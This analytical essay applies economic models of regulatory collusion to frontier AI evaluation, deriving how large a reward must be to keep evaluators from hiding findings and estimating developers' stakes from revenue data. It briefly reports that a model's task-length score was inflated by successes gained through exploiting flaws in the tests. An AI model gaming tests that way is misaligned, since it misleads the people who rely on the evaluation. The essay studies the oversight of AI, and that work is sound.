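# Why paying AI evaluators enough to prevent collusion becomes unaffordable when a model release is worth billions

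## Evaluators, developers and the price of silence

A pre-release evaluation tests what an AI model can do and whether its protections hold before the developer puts it on the market. This section concerns evaluations of frontier models, which *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) defines as general-purpose models no more than a year behind the best on a broad set of capability benchmarks. A bad result can cost the developer months of sales, while the people who obtained it may work for a small nonprofit or a government office. Economists who study regulation call the danger here collusion, in which an inspector keeps quiet about a problem and the inspected firm rewards the inspector for it. One remedy in their models is to pay inspectors for reporting problems, but that payment may have to be enormous when a single release is worth billions of dollars.

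### Who tests a model, and what a finding can change

The developer's own staff run the core tests. According to the Frontier Model Forum (2025), an industry body of AI developers, internal teams first check whether a model has a dangerous capability and then whether the safeguards against it are good enough. Outside evaluators confirm that work or add to it. They include nonprofits such as METR, commercial firms such as the consultancy Accenture, and government bodies such as the UK AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation.

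OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) lists the claims that evaluators usually test: that a model can do a certain thing when testers push it hard, that its safeguards withstand a certain attack, or that it does better or worse than another model under equal conditions. For example, when the UK institute tested the safeguards of OpenAI's GPT-5.5, it found a single attack pattern that got the model to produce forbidden hacking content across all the malicious requests OpenAI had supplied.

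A finding of that kind can delay a release because most leading developers have written down in advance how they will respond to one. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) note in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* that twelve companies have published safety frameworks since an international AI summit in Seoul in 2024. These frameworks typically set capability thresholds. According to the Frontier Model Forum, once a model crosses a threshold, the developer has to add safeguards, test them, and decide whether the remaining risk is acceptable for deployment. This takes time, and the developer may decide that the risk is unacceptable. Brundage and colleagues point to safety issues that the British and American institutes found before release and that developers then fixed.

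Many findings seem to change much less than that. The Belfer Center's *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?*, published in November 2026, covers 449 evaluation reports by outsiders. It identifies 179 findings that met its criteria for significant risk, and for 154 of them it found no specific and proportionate company response on the public record. Some companies may have made repairs without announcing them or crediting the evaluator, so the figure probably overstates how often developers do nothing. A developer has no reason to pay for silence about a finding it could publicly ignore without consequence, so the worry about collusion applies to findings that would delay a release, restrict it or frighten off customers.

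### Three roles

The economic theory of such deals starts from a three-tier hierarchy of principal, supervisor and agent, which Tirole (1985) describes in *Hierarchies and Bureaucracies*. The agent does the productive work, and the supervisor watches the agent and reports to the principal, who cannot see the work directly. Tirole's examples range from a government, its defence department and a contractor to a restaurant owner, a maître d' and a waiter. In *The Politics of Government Decision-Making*, Laffont and Tirole (1988) apply the hierarchy to a legislature, a regulatory agency and a regulated firm. The legislature lacks the time and expertise to study the firm, so it relies on the agency, whose expertise also allows it to hide things.

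For frontier AI, the agent is the developer and the supervisor is the evaluator. The principal is whoever wants the truth about the model and can reward or penalize the evaluator, whether that is a regulator, a legislature, or a funder acting for the public. The principal often has to take the evaluator's word. In its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR disclosed that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative about how far AI was speeding up the company's research. Anthropic's stated reason was that the material could help competitors. Outside readers therefore had METR's judgment without much of the evidence behind it.

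Laffont and Tirole's model doesn't fit AI in one respect. In the model, the legislature pays the agency, whereas AI evaluators depend on developers' goodwill for access and sometimes for money, as Brundage and colleagues observe. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator*, reports that Anthropic will pay Accenture to evaluate it, and that Anthropic thinks pooled or government funding would be better. So the agent (the developer) may already be paying the supervisor (the evaluator) openly before anyone proposes a secret deal, and the principal may have no budget for evaluation.

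### An invented case

Suppose a developer plans to release a model in a month and gives early access to an outside evaluator with thirty employees. One tester finds a way of questioning the model that gets serious help with planning an attack on a city's water supply, enough to get an amateur past the steps where amateurs normally fail. The tester saves the conversations and the method. If the evaluator reports the finding, the developer must build and test new safeguards while a rival takes its customers, and the developer's profit falls by $1 billion. The developer's stake, written Δ, is this difference between its profit if the finding stays hidden and its profit if the finding comes out.

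The saved conversations are hard evidence, which the evaluator can hide but cannot invent. Baliga, in *Monitoring and Collusion with "Soft" Information*, calls such evidence "verifiable but hideable". Anyone with access to the same model can repeat the questions, which would confirm a true finding and soon expose a made-up one. The agency in Laffont and Tirole's model works the same way. With some probability it learns the truth about the firm, and otherwise it learns nothing. If it learns nothing, it can only say so, but if it learns the truth, it can either prove it or claim to have found nothing.

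The evaluator's second option is concealment, where it has evidence of a problem but reports finding none. This lie is attractive because honest evaluators give the principal the same report when there is no problem or they missed it.

Real AI findings are not always this easy to verify. OpenAI's playbook describes METR's tests of GPT-5.4 on tasks of increasing length. The model at first appeared able to manage tasks that take a person about 13 hours, but the estimate fell to about 6 hours after human reviewers threw out successes it had achieved by exploiting flaws in the tests. That correction took a good deal of judgment, which is difficult for an outsider to check. Findings also depend on how much effort the evaluator makes. In one set of hacking tests by the UK institute, raising a model's computing allowance tenfold improved its performance by up to 59%, and performance was still climbing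 at the highest allowance. An evaluator that would rather not find anything could stop early. It would then have no evidence to conceal, but the public would be no better informed.

Laffont and Tirole leave this possibility out by treating the chance of discovery as fixed. Assuming hard evidence is therefore a simplification, but a useful one, because it separates the decision to stay silent from questions of skill and diligence. The assumption is also less restrictive than it looks. Baliga shows that a principal can still gain from employing a supervisor when the information is soft (unverifiable) and all three parties can collude.

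### What silence can be bought with

If the principal could observe every payment between evaluator and developer, a flat salary would be enough to get the truth. Tirole illustrates this with a factory supervisor who samples a worker's output for faulty pieces. A supervisor on a fixed wage has no reason to lie about the count. But if the worker can secretly reward the supervisor, the two do better by hiding the faults and sharing the gain, so a flat salary no longer ensures honest reports. In this bare example the reports become worthless, and the principal would not bother to hire a supervisor. Tirole notes that the result is extreme. A principal who later sees some independent sign of quality can tie the supervisor's pay to it.

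The secret reward is a side payment, meaning anything of value, in money or in kind, that the developer gives the evaluator for silence without the principal seeing it. Tirole writes hidden transfers as sums of money only for convenience, and says they are non-monetary in most of the situations he has in mind. Cash is too easy to use as proof. He mentions defence contractors who give jobs to the civil servants they dealt with, and who take the blame for the government's failures. Laffont and Tirole call monetary bribes feasible but uncommon, and consider the hope of a later job in the industry more pervasive. They also mention friendships between officials and firms, and firms that do an agency a favour by not criticising it in public.

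Counterparts in AI evaluation are easy to find. The developer in the invented case could renew the evaluator's contract, offer the lead tester a well-paid job next year, donate computing time, or promise early access to its next model. Access may be the most valuable of these to an organisation that only tests unreleased models, and developers have a lot of discretion over it. For example, OpenAI's chief executive promised outside researchers "employee level" access, but NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) describes a pilot that appears much more restrictive.

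Each of these benefits can also be given for innocent reasons. Companies hire testers because they are good at testing, and they renew contracts with evaluators whose work they value. This makes a side payment in kind hard to prove. Tirole's contractor can always say that he hired the official for his talent. The principal may therefore see the benefit and still be unable to show that it was given in exchange for anything. De Chiara and Schwarz (2023) argue in *A Dynamic Theory of Regulatory Capture* that a firm may even want its hiring of former regulators to be public. The hire shows the next regulator that accommodating the firm is rewarded, whereas advertising a bribe would invite an investigation.

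A deal of this kind has two practical weaknesses. First, no court will enforce it, so the developer might benefit from the evaluator's silence and then not provide the job. Tirole's answer is that people who expect to deal with each other again have a reason to keep unwritten promises. An evaluator that works with the same few developers on model after model is in that position. Second, the deal is wasteful. A benefit in kind is usually worth less to the recipient than it costs the giver, and both sides run a legal risk. Laffont and Tirole capture this by assuming that one dollar's worth of benefit to the agency costs the firm more than a dollar. If the transfer cost, written k, is 2, the developer must spend $2 to make the evaluator $1 better off.

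Tirole's evidence for such deals is what he calls "casual empiricism", supported by sociological studies of French offices and factories and by work on American defence procurement. This evidence makes the mechanism believable in hierarchies generally, but it does not show how often AI evaluators receive such offers, let alone accept them.

### The argument in steps

With these pieces in place, the claim that honest reporting becomes unaffordable can be set out as follows.

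1. An evaluator that finds a serious problem can report that it found nothing.
2. The developer can compensate the evaluator for doing so, in money or in kind, in ways the principal cannot see or cannot prove.
3. The developer comes out ahead on any deal that costs it less than its stake, so it will pay up to its stake if it has to.
4. The principal must therefore offer a reward for reporting that at least matches what the evaluator could get for silence.
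5. For a frontier model the stake is very large, perhaps billions of dollars.
6. The bodies that would pay the reward on the public's behalf have little money.
7. So they cannot pay it.

Step 4 follows from the first three steps if the evaluator always takes the larger payment, and step 7 follows from steps 4 to 6. In the invented case, the developer would spend up to $1 billion to keep the finding out of the report. At a transfer cost of 2, that would give the evaluator $500 million worth of benefits. The reward for reporting this one finding would therefore have to be at least $500 million, paid to an organisation of thirty people.

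This argument is about incentives and is not an accusation that any evaluator has sold its silence. METR's open statement about its redactions is, if anything, the opposite. The argument also matters without a scandal. Laffont and Tirole regard visible attempts at capture as a small part of the problem. The larger part, in their view, is the rules that organisations adopt to prevent collusion and the effects of those rules on everyone subject to them. A principal deciding how to pay evaluators has to choose such rules before knowing who would be tempted.

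Each premise could be false. A second evaluator with the same evidence would undermine the first premise, and a real risk of punishment would make the deal in the second and third less attractive. The fourth would not follow for a tester who would refuse any amount of money. The fifth and sixth are factual claims about revenues and budgets. The following sections test the premises and then look for a cheaper substitute for the reward.

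## How the models derive the reward for honest reporting

The $500 million reward in the invented case is the developer's stake divided by its transfer cost. Two models justify that division. Tirole (1986) worked out the condition a contract must meet to keep supervisor and agent from colluding. Laffont and Tirole derived a price from that condition in a 1988 working paper, published in 1991. AI testing only partly meets the assumptions of both models, and the price changes a lot when some of them fail.

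### Four possible states

In Tirole's model, an agent's output depends on its effort and on a circumstance nobody controls, such as the quality of its machinery. The agent knows how good the machinery is, but the principal sees only the output. An agent with good machinery can therefore work less, match the output of a hard-working agent with bad machinery, and collect the same pay. The machinery can be good or bad, and the supervisor either learns which or learns nothing, so the model has four states.

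For an AI developer, the fact worth hiding is a serious flaw in the model. The four states then look like this:

| State | What the evaluator can report | What the developer gains from a report of nothing |
|---|---|---|
| The model has a serious flaw and the evaluator can prove it | The flaw, or nothing | Its whole stake, Δ |
| The model has a serious flaw and the evaluator missed it | Nothing | No gain, since the evaluator has nothing to hide |
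| The model has no serious flaw and the evaluator has no proof of that | Nothing | No gain, for the same reason |
| The model has no serious flaw and the evaluator can prove it | The proof, or nothing | No gain, since the developer would want the proof published |

The last state is probably rare in AI testing, because failing to find a dangerous capability doesn't prove that the model lacks it. This doesn't affect the reward, because the principal needs to worry about collusion only in the first state, where the developer has a reason to buy silence.

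The table also depends on the evaluator being unable to forge evidence. If it could forge evidence, a reward for bad findings would tempt it to invent them in the other three states, and it could demand money from the developer for not doing so. Baliga found that supervision could still have some value in that case, and Faure-Grimaud, Laffont and Martimort (2003) found the same in *Collusion, Delegation and Supervision with Soft Information* for colluders who don't know everything about each other. But a simple payment for bad news would no longer be safe, especially one of $500 million.

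### Why a flat wage stops working

A flat salary is enough to get honest reports as long as secret payments are impossible. It is also the cheapest arrangement, because the supervisor in Tirole's model dislikes risk and a flat salary carries none.

Tirole then lets the supervisor and the agent sign a side contract of their own, out of the principal's sight. They will sign one whenever silence leaves the two of them with more to share than a report would. To prevent this, the principal has to offer terms that satisfy what economists call a coalition incentive constraint:

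supervisor's pay after reporting + agent's payoff after reporting ≥ supervisor's pay after silence + agent's payoff after silence

Rearranged, the constraint requires the supervisor's extra pay for reporting to be at least as large as the agent's loss from the report. Under a flat wage the extra pay is zero, so the constraint fails whenever the agent has anything to lose.

The constraint applies to the developer and evaluator's total payoff, so the required reward is the same whether the developer would keep most of the gain from colluding or give nearly all of it to the evaluator. Mookherjee, Motta and Tsumagari (2014), in *Weak Ex Ante Collusion and Design of Supervisory Institutions*, find in a much richer model that bargaining power doesn't affect what the principal can achieve, provided that neither colluder can commit in advance to what it will do if their negotiations fail.

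### From the constraint to a price

In Laffont and Tirole's model, a firm carries out a project for the government. The project's cost depends on the firm's technology and on how hard its managers try to save money. Congress observes the final cost, but not the technology or the managers' effort.

Suppose, using invented figures, that a firm whose managers make no effort to cut costs would spend $100 million with poor technology and $90 million with good technology. Congress wants the cost down to $80 million and pays managers $10 million for the effort this would take with poor technology. Managers with good technology receive the same payment but need to cut only half as much. If $2.5 million would compensate them for that effort, they gain the other $7.5 million. Economists call this gain an information rent, and Laffont and Tirole write it as Φ.

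With probability p, the agency obtains proof of which technology the firm has. If the proof shows that the technology is good, Congress cuts the managers' pay and the rent falls to zero. The firm therefore loses Φ from an honest report, just as the developer loses Δ.

Laffont and Tirole write the firm's transfer cost as 1 + λ_f. The λ_f covers wasted value, legal risk, officials' unease about betraying the public, and the cost of organising the favour. They expect organising to cost a firm little, though it can cost a large group of consumers a substantial amount.

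Let s₁ be the agency's income when it reports the damaging evidence and s₀ its income when it reports nothing. To buy silence, the firm has to make up the difference, which costs it (1 + λ_f)(s₁ − s₀). The deal is not worth making if

(1 + λ_f)(s₁ − s₀) ≥ Φ.

Congress raises its money through taxes that do some economic damage, so it wants to pay the agency as little as possible. It sets s₀ at the lowest income the agency will accept. It can't widen the gap by paying less than that for silence, because the agency would refuse to take part. The whole gap has to come from extra pay for the damaging report, and Congress makes it just large enough:

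s₁ = s₀ + Φ/(1 + λ_f).

For AI evaluation, the stake Δ replaces Φ, the transfer cost k replaces 1 + λ_f, and the reward R is s₁ − s₀. The condition becomes R ≥ Δ/k, so the smallest sufficient reward is R = Δ/k. At that amount the evaluator is indifferent between reporting and colluding and is assumed to report, though even a dollar more would make reporting the better choice.

In the invented case, with Δ at $1 billion and k at 2, the developer's position under different rewards is as follows:

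| Reward for reporting | Developer's cost of matching it | Developer's gain from silence after paying |
|---|---|---|
| $10 million | $20 million | $980 million |
| $100 million | $200 million | $800 million |
| $400 million | $800 million | $200 million |
| $500 million | $1 billion | Nothing |
| $600 million | $1.2 billion | A loss of $200 million |

A reward of $400 million fails as completely as one of $10 million. It raises the amount the developer must pay for the evaluator's silence, but the developer still pays it. A limited reward can still help if the principal expects findings of different sizes. A $50 million reward would secure honest reports of any finding with a stake of up to $100 million. It would fail only for larger ones, though these may include the findings the public most needs to hear about.

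The transfer cost affects the reward as much as the stake does. If secret favours reached the evaluator without loss, k would be 1 and the reward would have to be the full $1 billion. A k of 4 would reduce it to $250 million, and a k of 20 to $50 million. When k is infinite, which is Laffont and Tirole's benchmark case, the developer cannot pay for silence and the flat wage works again.

### Why not put up with some collusion?

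The principal loses nothing by considering only contracts that leave no profitable side deal, even though paying $500 million to prevent a deal may seem extravagant compared with keeping the money and tolerating an occasional false report. This follows from the equivalence principle, which Laffont and Tirole call the collusion-proofness principle. For any contract under which the supervisor and agent collude, there is another under which they don't and which serves the principal at least as well.

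Laffont and Tirole prove this in two steps. First, they set out conditions that hold under any contract. Neither the agency nor the firm can end up worse off than if it had refused to take part. When the agency holds evidence, it and the firm must together get at least as much as they could by acting as if it held none, because they can still send Congress any message they could have sent without the evidence. Among the outcomes that meet these conditions, the best one for Congress involves no secret payments, since each payment wastes money that Congress ultimately has to replace. Second, they write down a contract that achieves this outcome. The agency's income depends only on what it reports, and nobody can gain by lying or bribing.

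The principle allows the principal to prevent collusion without paying R. For example, the principal can base no decision on the evaluator's report, which leaves the developer with nothing to buy. There are also contracts between these two extremes. In Laffont and Tirole's model, Congress chooses one that both pays the agency and reduces the firm's rent.

The principle also has limits within the theory. Laffont and Tirole find that bribes can be useful when the information is unverifiable, because the people paying them may know the truth and can make their payments depend on it. When they add an environmental group that can also pay the agency, they assume that its payments waste more than taxation does. Without that assumption, Congress might do better to let the group pay part of the agency's income.

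The source of the reward is a more serious problem for AI. In the $80 million project, Congress overpays the firm by $7.5 million if the agency stays silent. If the agency reports, Congress saves that $7.5 million and, at a transfer cost of 2, owes the agency $3.75 million. In general, the saving is Φ and the reward is Φ/k, where k is the transfer cost, so the reward never exceeds the saving and Congress can always pay it out of that saving.

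AI testing has no such saving. When a finding delays a release, the developer loses $1 billion of profit that would have come from its customers, and none of that money goes to the principal. The principal's benefit is an averted harm, which may be worth far more than $500 million to the public but can't be used to pay an evaluator. The proof of the equivalence principle assumes Congress can make whatever payments the best contract requires, so it is of little help to a principal with a small budget. A government could put itself in Congress's position by collecting money from developers, for instance through a levy, but it would have to set that up separately.

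### Promised reward and expected cost

The evaluator receives the $500 million only for reporting a serious finding, so the average cost is much lower. Suppose one model in ten has a serious flaw and the evaluator finds such flaws half the time. The chance of a serious finding is then 5%, and the expected cost is 5% of $500 million, or $25 million per evaluation. In general, the expected cost is the chance of a serious finding multiplied by Δ/k.

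Economists would put the cost to society lower still, because a reward moves money from taxpayers to the evaluator, and society's main loss is the damage done by the taxes. Laffont and Tirole cite estimates of about 30 cents per dollar for the United States, which would make the social cost $7.5 million per evaluation. They also consider an agency that signs its contract before it learns anything and cares only about the worst that can happen. This agency places no value on the chance of a reward, so the entire payment counts as a loss in addition to the damage from taxation, which brings the social cost to $32.5 million.

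These averages matter to a legislature deciding whether the scheme is worth having, but they don't affect the evaluator's decision to accept or refuse the developer's offer. By the time the developer makes that offer, the evaluator already has the evidence, so it compares the developer's favours, worth up to $500 million, with what it will actually receive for reporting. If the principal has set aside only the $25 million average, it can pay no more than that, and the developer can outbid the principal for a little over $50 million.

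For the same reason, the principal can't spread the reward evenly. Paying the evaluator $25 million for every evaluation, whatever it reports, would cost the same on average as paying $500 million for one report in twenty. But the evaluator would also receive the $25 million after a false report, so the payment would again be a flat wage, despite its size.

A fund that saves up between findings could still run short. If it received $25 million per evaluation, it would have collected $500 million after twenty. If findings are independent, the chance of no finding in those twenty evaluations is about 36%, the chance of exactly one is about 38%, and the chance of two or more is about 26%. With two or more, the fund would owe at least $1 billion. It could also owe $500 million after the first evaluation. Assuming independence favors the fund, because a method of attack that works on one company's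 model may work on another's.

In Tirole's model, the supervisor's tolerance for risk affects how much of the expected cost the principal could recover by offering a lower salary.

The reward might also lead to more findings, because an evaluator that could earn $500 million would surely look harder. If it found every serious flaw instead of half of them, the expected cost would double to $50 million. This isn't necessarily a drawback, since the public would get better testing. *Brave New Data* (2026) models searching and disclosure together. An expert decides what to look for and how hard to look, and can then withhold evidence but can't fabricate it. The principal commits in advance to a payment that depends on what the expert shows. However, the model doesn't include a firm that could buy the expert's silence, so the payments only have to make the search worthwhile.

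### What the developer knows

The formula assumes that the developer knows what the evaluator found. If it doesn't, the reward could be far smaller, because the developer would have to promise its favour in return for any clean report, and 95% of reports would have been clean anyway. A 5% chance of saving $1 billion is worth $50 million. At a transfer cost of 2, the developer could offer at most $25 million in benefits per evaluation, so a reward of $25 million would be enough to outweigh the offer. Laffont and Tirole make a similar adjustment for consumers who don't know the facts they would like to suppress, and whose offers shrink in line with the probability that there is anything to suppress.

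It would be hard to keep the developer from learning what the evaluator found, though. An evaluator that wants to sell its silence can show the developer the evidence, as Laffont and Tirole point out about the agency in their model, and evidence that would convince a regulator will also convince the developer.

Developers also have good reason to see findings early, since they can't fix a problem nobody has told them about. Brundage and colleagues argue that developers have a limited ability to understand the risks of their own systems. In the economic models the agent knows its secret from the start, whereas an AI developer may first hear of a flaw from the evaluator, but once it has, its incentive to pay is the same. So this assumption fits AI testing fairly well, and a principal shouldn't count on the lower figure.

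### How smoothly the two can bargain

In the basic model, secret bargaining always succeeds when there is a gain to share, so the only obstacle to collusion is the fixed loss on each transfer. Mookherjee and colleagues describe how later economists dropped that loss and looked for obstacles in the bargaining itself. Dropping the loss alone sets k to 1 and doubles the reward in the invented example to $1 billion, but obstacles in the bargaining lower it again.

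One likely obstacle to collusion is that the evaluator doesn't know the developer's stake. Suppose it thinks silence is equally likely to be worth $200 million or $1 billion to the developer, and it can make only one demand. With k at 2, it could ask for $100 million worth of benefits and be sure of getting them, or ask for $500 million with an even chance of success. On a flat wage, the larger demand is worth $250 million on average, so the evaluator does better to make it. If the stake is $200 million, the developer refuses and the finding comes out without any reward. But the developer accepts if the stake is $1 billion, so the evaluator's uncertainty doesn't prevent collusion over the largest findings.

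A principal can also deliberately keep one party uninformed. Ortner and Chassang (2017), in *Making Corruption Harder*, study a monitor who observes a crime and can destroy the evidence in exchange for a bribe. With fixed pay, they reach much the same result as Laffont and Tirole. The principal must raise the monitor's wage until monitor and criminal have no joint gain from lying, which Ortner and Chassang call "excessively expensive". Hiding the monitor's exact pay from the criminal can cut the cost by more than half in the simplest version of their model.

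Doubts about the developer's promise also lower the required reward. Suppose the developer would provide the job or the contract next year, but the evaluator thinks there is only an even chance that it will. Each promised benefit is then worth half as much to the evaluator, k rises from 2 to 4, and the required reward falls to $250 million. A long relationship would remove much of that doubt. Friendship also hurts the principal. Mookherjee and colleagues find that the principal does worse the more the supervisor cares about the agent's welfare.

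### More evaluators and more buyers

The basic model has one supervisor, so the developer has to silence only one organisation. If a second supervisor held the same evidence, the developer would have to silence both, and a smaller reward could keep each one honest unless the two bargained as a group.

Extra buyers raise the required reward. Suppose a cloud company that hosts the model would lose $300 million from a delay and also faces a transfer cost of 2. It could add $150 million to the developer's $500 million bribe, so the reward would have to rise to $650 million. The stake in the formula should therefore include the losses of everyone who would be hurt by the report and is able to pay.

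Laffont and Tirole show that such buyers need not be allies. In their example, a polluting firm wants Congress to stay ignorant so that the firm can keep its rent, while environmentalists want the same because an ignorant Congress orders less production. The two groups want the agency to hide different facts, and Congress has to reward it for revealing either one. People who would benefit from the truth don't offset this pressure, because they have no reason to pay an agency that already earns more by reporting, and the agency can't credibly threaten to hide its evidence from them.

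### Whether the principal pays

The derivation so far assumes that the principal will pay the reward once it has the evidence. If the evaluator doubts this, the promised reward has to be Δ/k divided by the probability the evaluator assigns to being paid. At 80%, the promised reward has to be $625 million, and at 50% it has to be $1 billion.

An AI evaluator could reasonably doubt that it will be paid the promised reward. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' *Jean Tirole* (2014), the background paper for Tirole's Nobel prize, describes a similar problem in ordinary regulation. Once a firm has invested in cutting its costs, the regulator may be tempted to lower the price and take the saving, and a firm that expects this may decide not to invest. An evaluator that has handed over its evidence is in the same position, because the principal already has what it wanted and now owes $500 million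 to an organisation of thirty people, which a legislature might find very hard to defend. A binding contract would help, but the parties can still renegotiate it. An evaluator that needs next year's grant from the same funder might agree to take less, and if it foresees this, it will already trust the promise less when the developer offers a bribe.

The principal may also fail to carry out the inspection. *Incentives for Corruptible Auditors in the Absence of Commitment* (Khalil and Lawarree, 2006) considers a principal that can't commit to auditing. If the agent can compromise the auditor's independence fairly easily, the auditor can be completely useless, and even very stiff penalties for fraud won't make the audit worth doing. In that case raising the reward doesn't help, because the principal won't order the audit. The usual remedy is to pay someone else separately to do the audit. *AI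 Alignment via Incentives and Correction* (2026), which studies the oversight of AI systems, notes that this can restore the commitment the principal lacks but also creates the opportunity for collusion.

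## The developer's stake and the evaluator's budget

The reward R = Δ/k rises in proportion to the developer's stake, so whether it is affordable depends on how large real stakes are. The invented case used a round figure of $1 billion. Anthropic's and OpenAI's 2026 sales figures allow a rough check of that number, and some evaluators and funders have disclosed enough about their finances for a comparison.

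### What a reported finding costs the developer

The stake is the difference the evaluator's report makes to the developer's profit, so it excludes anything the developer would earn or spend either way. It leaves out the cost of training the model, which the developer has already paid by the time of the test, and most of the income from older models, which stay on sale while the new one is delayed.

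A bad finding usually delays the developer, who would lose the model's whole value only if the finding kept it off the market for good. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, notes that OpenAI and Anthropic both reported slowing reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which a model learns from rewards, after a series of incidents in which AI systems misbehaved. They were reacting to incidents rather than to an outsider's test, but a bad test result would probably lead to the same kind of response.

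A finding can also force the developer to add a permanent safeguard, which costs money if it turns away paying customers. According to Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 shows $16.3 billion in revenue*, Anthropic estimated in the prospectus for its planned share sale that 5% to 7% of its 2026 revenue came from customers it later found to be breaking its usage policies. On its first-half revenue of $16.3 billion, that would be between $815 million and $1.14 billion. Screening out all of these customers from the start would have cost Anthropic that much in sales, though few findings would have such a wide effect. If the developer instead restricts the launch to selected customers, it loses part of the new model's sales.

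The stake also depends on whether the developer would fix the water-supply flaw if the evaluator stayed silent. If it would fix the flaw before release either way, the release would be delayed either way, and silence would spare the developer only the embarrassment of a published report and the loss of customers it might scare off. The $1 billion stake in the invented case applies to a developer that would use the evaluator's silence to release the model on schedule with the flaw still in it.

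### An estimate from Anthropic's prospectus

Revenue of $16.3 billion over the 181 days of the first half of 2026 comes to about $90 million a day. If a new model would add 20% to revenue, and half of the added revenue would be profit, a day's delay costs $90 million × 0.2 × 0.5, or $9 million. Both of those figures are assumptions and don't come from the prospectus. At $9 million a day, a stake of $1 billion corresponds to a delay of about 111 days.

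The relevant margin is what remains of an extra dollar of sales after the extra costs that come with it. A 50% margin may therefore be reasonable, even though Nolan gives Anthropic's adjusted operating margin, which leaves out share-based pay and some charitable gifts, as 19% in the second quarter and minus 13% in the first. Those operating margins include many costs that a delay wouldn't save, such as most salaries and the training of future models.

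According to the prospectus figures in Franzen (2026), *Anthropic files to go public on NASDAQ as $ANT*, Anthropic spent $8.95 billion on computing and infrastructure in the half-year and $3.17 billion on sales, marketing and partnerships. If computing costs rose in proportion to revenue and no other costs did, an extra dollar of revenue would bring about 45 cents of profit. If sales, marketing and partnership costs rose in proportion too, it would bring about 26 cents. But some of the computing was presumably used for training rather than serving customers, which would push the margin above 45%. A 50% margin on extra revenue is therefore plausible, but it could easily be off by 20 points in either direction.

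The 20% is harder to defend because one model's effect is difficult to separate from the rest of the company's growth. SiliconANGLE puts Anthropic's second-quarter revenue at $11.6 billion, which leaves $4.7 billion for the first quarter, so sales more than doubled. A major new model might therefore add far more than 20%, and a minor update might add almost nothing.

The first-half average of $90 million a day is also out of date because of this growth. *OpenAI's revenue run rate nears $70 billion* (The News International, 2026) reports that Anthropic's annualized revenue, which is its recent pace of sales extended over a full year, had passed $65 billion by the end of July. That is $178 million a day, about twice the earlier figure.

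OpenAI's latest reported annualized revenue is about $50 billion as of the end of November, or $137 million a day, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI's Annualized Revenue Holds at About $50 Billion Through November* (2026). Earlier reports disagreed. The News International reported in late September that OpenAI was approaching $70 billion. Dina (2026), in *OpenAI revenue gap came from 'OpenAI's own investors'*, cites a Financial Times report of nearly $50 billion for that month and a Bloomberg report that OpenAI expected to reach $70 billion by the end of the year. The November figure is consistent with the Financial Times report, and EconoTimes describes it as unchanged over two months.

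The estimate is sensitive to all three inputs:

| Developer and pace of sales | Revenue added by the new model | Profit on added revenue | Cost of a day's delay | Delay that costs $1 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, first half of 2026 | 20% | 50% | $9 million | 111 days |
| Anthropic, end of July | 20% | 50% | $18 million | 56 days |
| Anthropic, end of July, minor update | 5% | 25% | $2.2 million | About 450 days |
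| Anthropic, end of July, major new model | 40% | 80% | $57 million | 18 days |
| OpenAI, end of November | 20% | 50% | $14 million | 73 days |

A stake of $1 billion is therefore too high for a routine problem with a minor update and too low for a finding that delays a major model for a couple of months. Even shorter delays require large rewards. At Anthropic's July pace, with the original 20% and 50%, a one-week delay costs about $125 million, so the reward at a transfer cost of 2 would have to be about $62 million. For a 30-day delay, it would have to be $267 million.

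In these figures, each day's added sales are a permanent loss. That is correct if the model's successor will arrive on a fixed date, because a delay then shortens the time the model is on sale. But if customers wait and the model stays on sale for just as long, the developer gets the same money later. A model that adds $9 million a day for a year brings in about $3.3 billion. If the developer receives all of it 111 days late, and its cost of capital is 10% a year, the loss is about $100 million. The stake would then be a tenth of the first estimate, and the reward would be $50 million.

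Customers who pay by use and have no long-term contract have little reason to wait for a delayed model. Franzen reports that usage-based sales supplied 80% of Anthropic's revenue in the first half of the year, and that much of its revenue lacks long-term customer commitments. This suggests that a developer that delays a model would lose a good part of the income from it to competitors, at least when one of them sells a comparable model.

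### What makes the stake larger or smaller

A developer can lose existing customers if a rival releases a model during the delay. If a competitor took 2% of Anthropic's business for a year, Anthropic would lose $1.3 billion of revenue at the July pace of sales, or $650 million of profit at a 50% margin, in addition to the cost of the delay. Companies' positions in this market can change within months. OpenAI's sales grew by 18% between the first and second quarters of 2026, to $6.7 billion, while Anthropic's more than doubled.

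A pending share sale also raises the stake. Nolan cites media reports that Anthropic was aiming for a valuation of between $1.5 trillion and $2 trillion. If a bad report just before the sale reduced that valuation by 0.1%, the company's owners would lose $1.5 billion to $2 billion on paper, which is more than the whole stake in the invented case. The company itself would lose much less, because it receives money only for the new shares it sells. If it sold $50 billion worth, it would lose $50 million.

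The stake should include the owners' other losses only if the owners could help pay for the evaluator's silence. Thousands of small shareholders could hardly organise this in secret, but a few executives with large holdings already decide what the company does, and they might spend its money to protect their own.

Long-term commitments to pay for computing also raise the developer's stake. A company that must pay for its computers even when they stand idle saves very little by selling less, so it loses more profit on each missed sale. Franzen describes one equipment lease that commits Anthropic to about $125.2 billion in rent over five years, or $69 million a day. The rent itself is not part of the stake, because Anthropic owes it whether or not a finding comes out.

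A company that is close to missing a payment has much more to lose. Anthropic warns in the prospectus that failing to meet certain obligations could trigger defaults across its other agreements. Its operations generated $3.9 billion in net cash in the first half of 2026, so a delay of a few weeks would probably not cause it to miss those obligations. A weaker developer with similar commitments might be in danger of default, and its stake could then approach the value of the whole company.

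The developer's stake is smaller if someone else is likely to find the flaw anyway. Once a model is public, many people try to get around its protections. Suppose there is a 60% chance that one of them soon finds the same way to get help with an attack on a water supply, and that the developer would then have to withdraw the model and lose the same $1 billion. The evaluator's silence would save the developer $400 million on average, and the required reward would fall to $200 million.

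If a discovery after release would cost the developer $2 billion instead, its expected loss from staying silent would be $1.2 billion, compared with $1 billion if the evaluator reported the flaw. The developer would then do better to delay the launch and fix the flaw, and would have no reason to buy the evaluator's silence. This calculation excludes the chance that the secret deal itself is discovered, which is separate because an outsider can find the flaw without learning that an evaluator found it first.

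The stake is also lower when a flaw is quick to fix. If the developer could repair it in three days, it would lose $27 million at $9 million a day, and a reward of $13.5 million would be enough. A principal could therefore afford to reward honest reports of easily repaired flaws on a much smaller budget than it would need for flaws that take months to fix.

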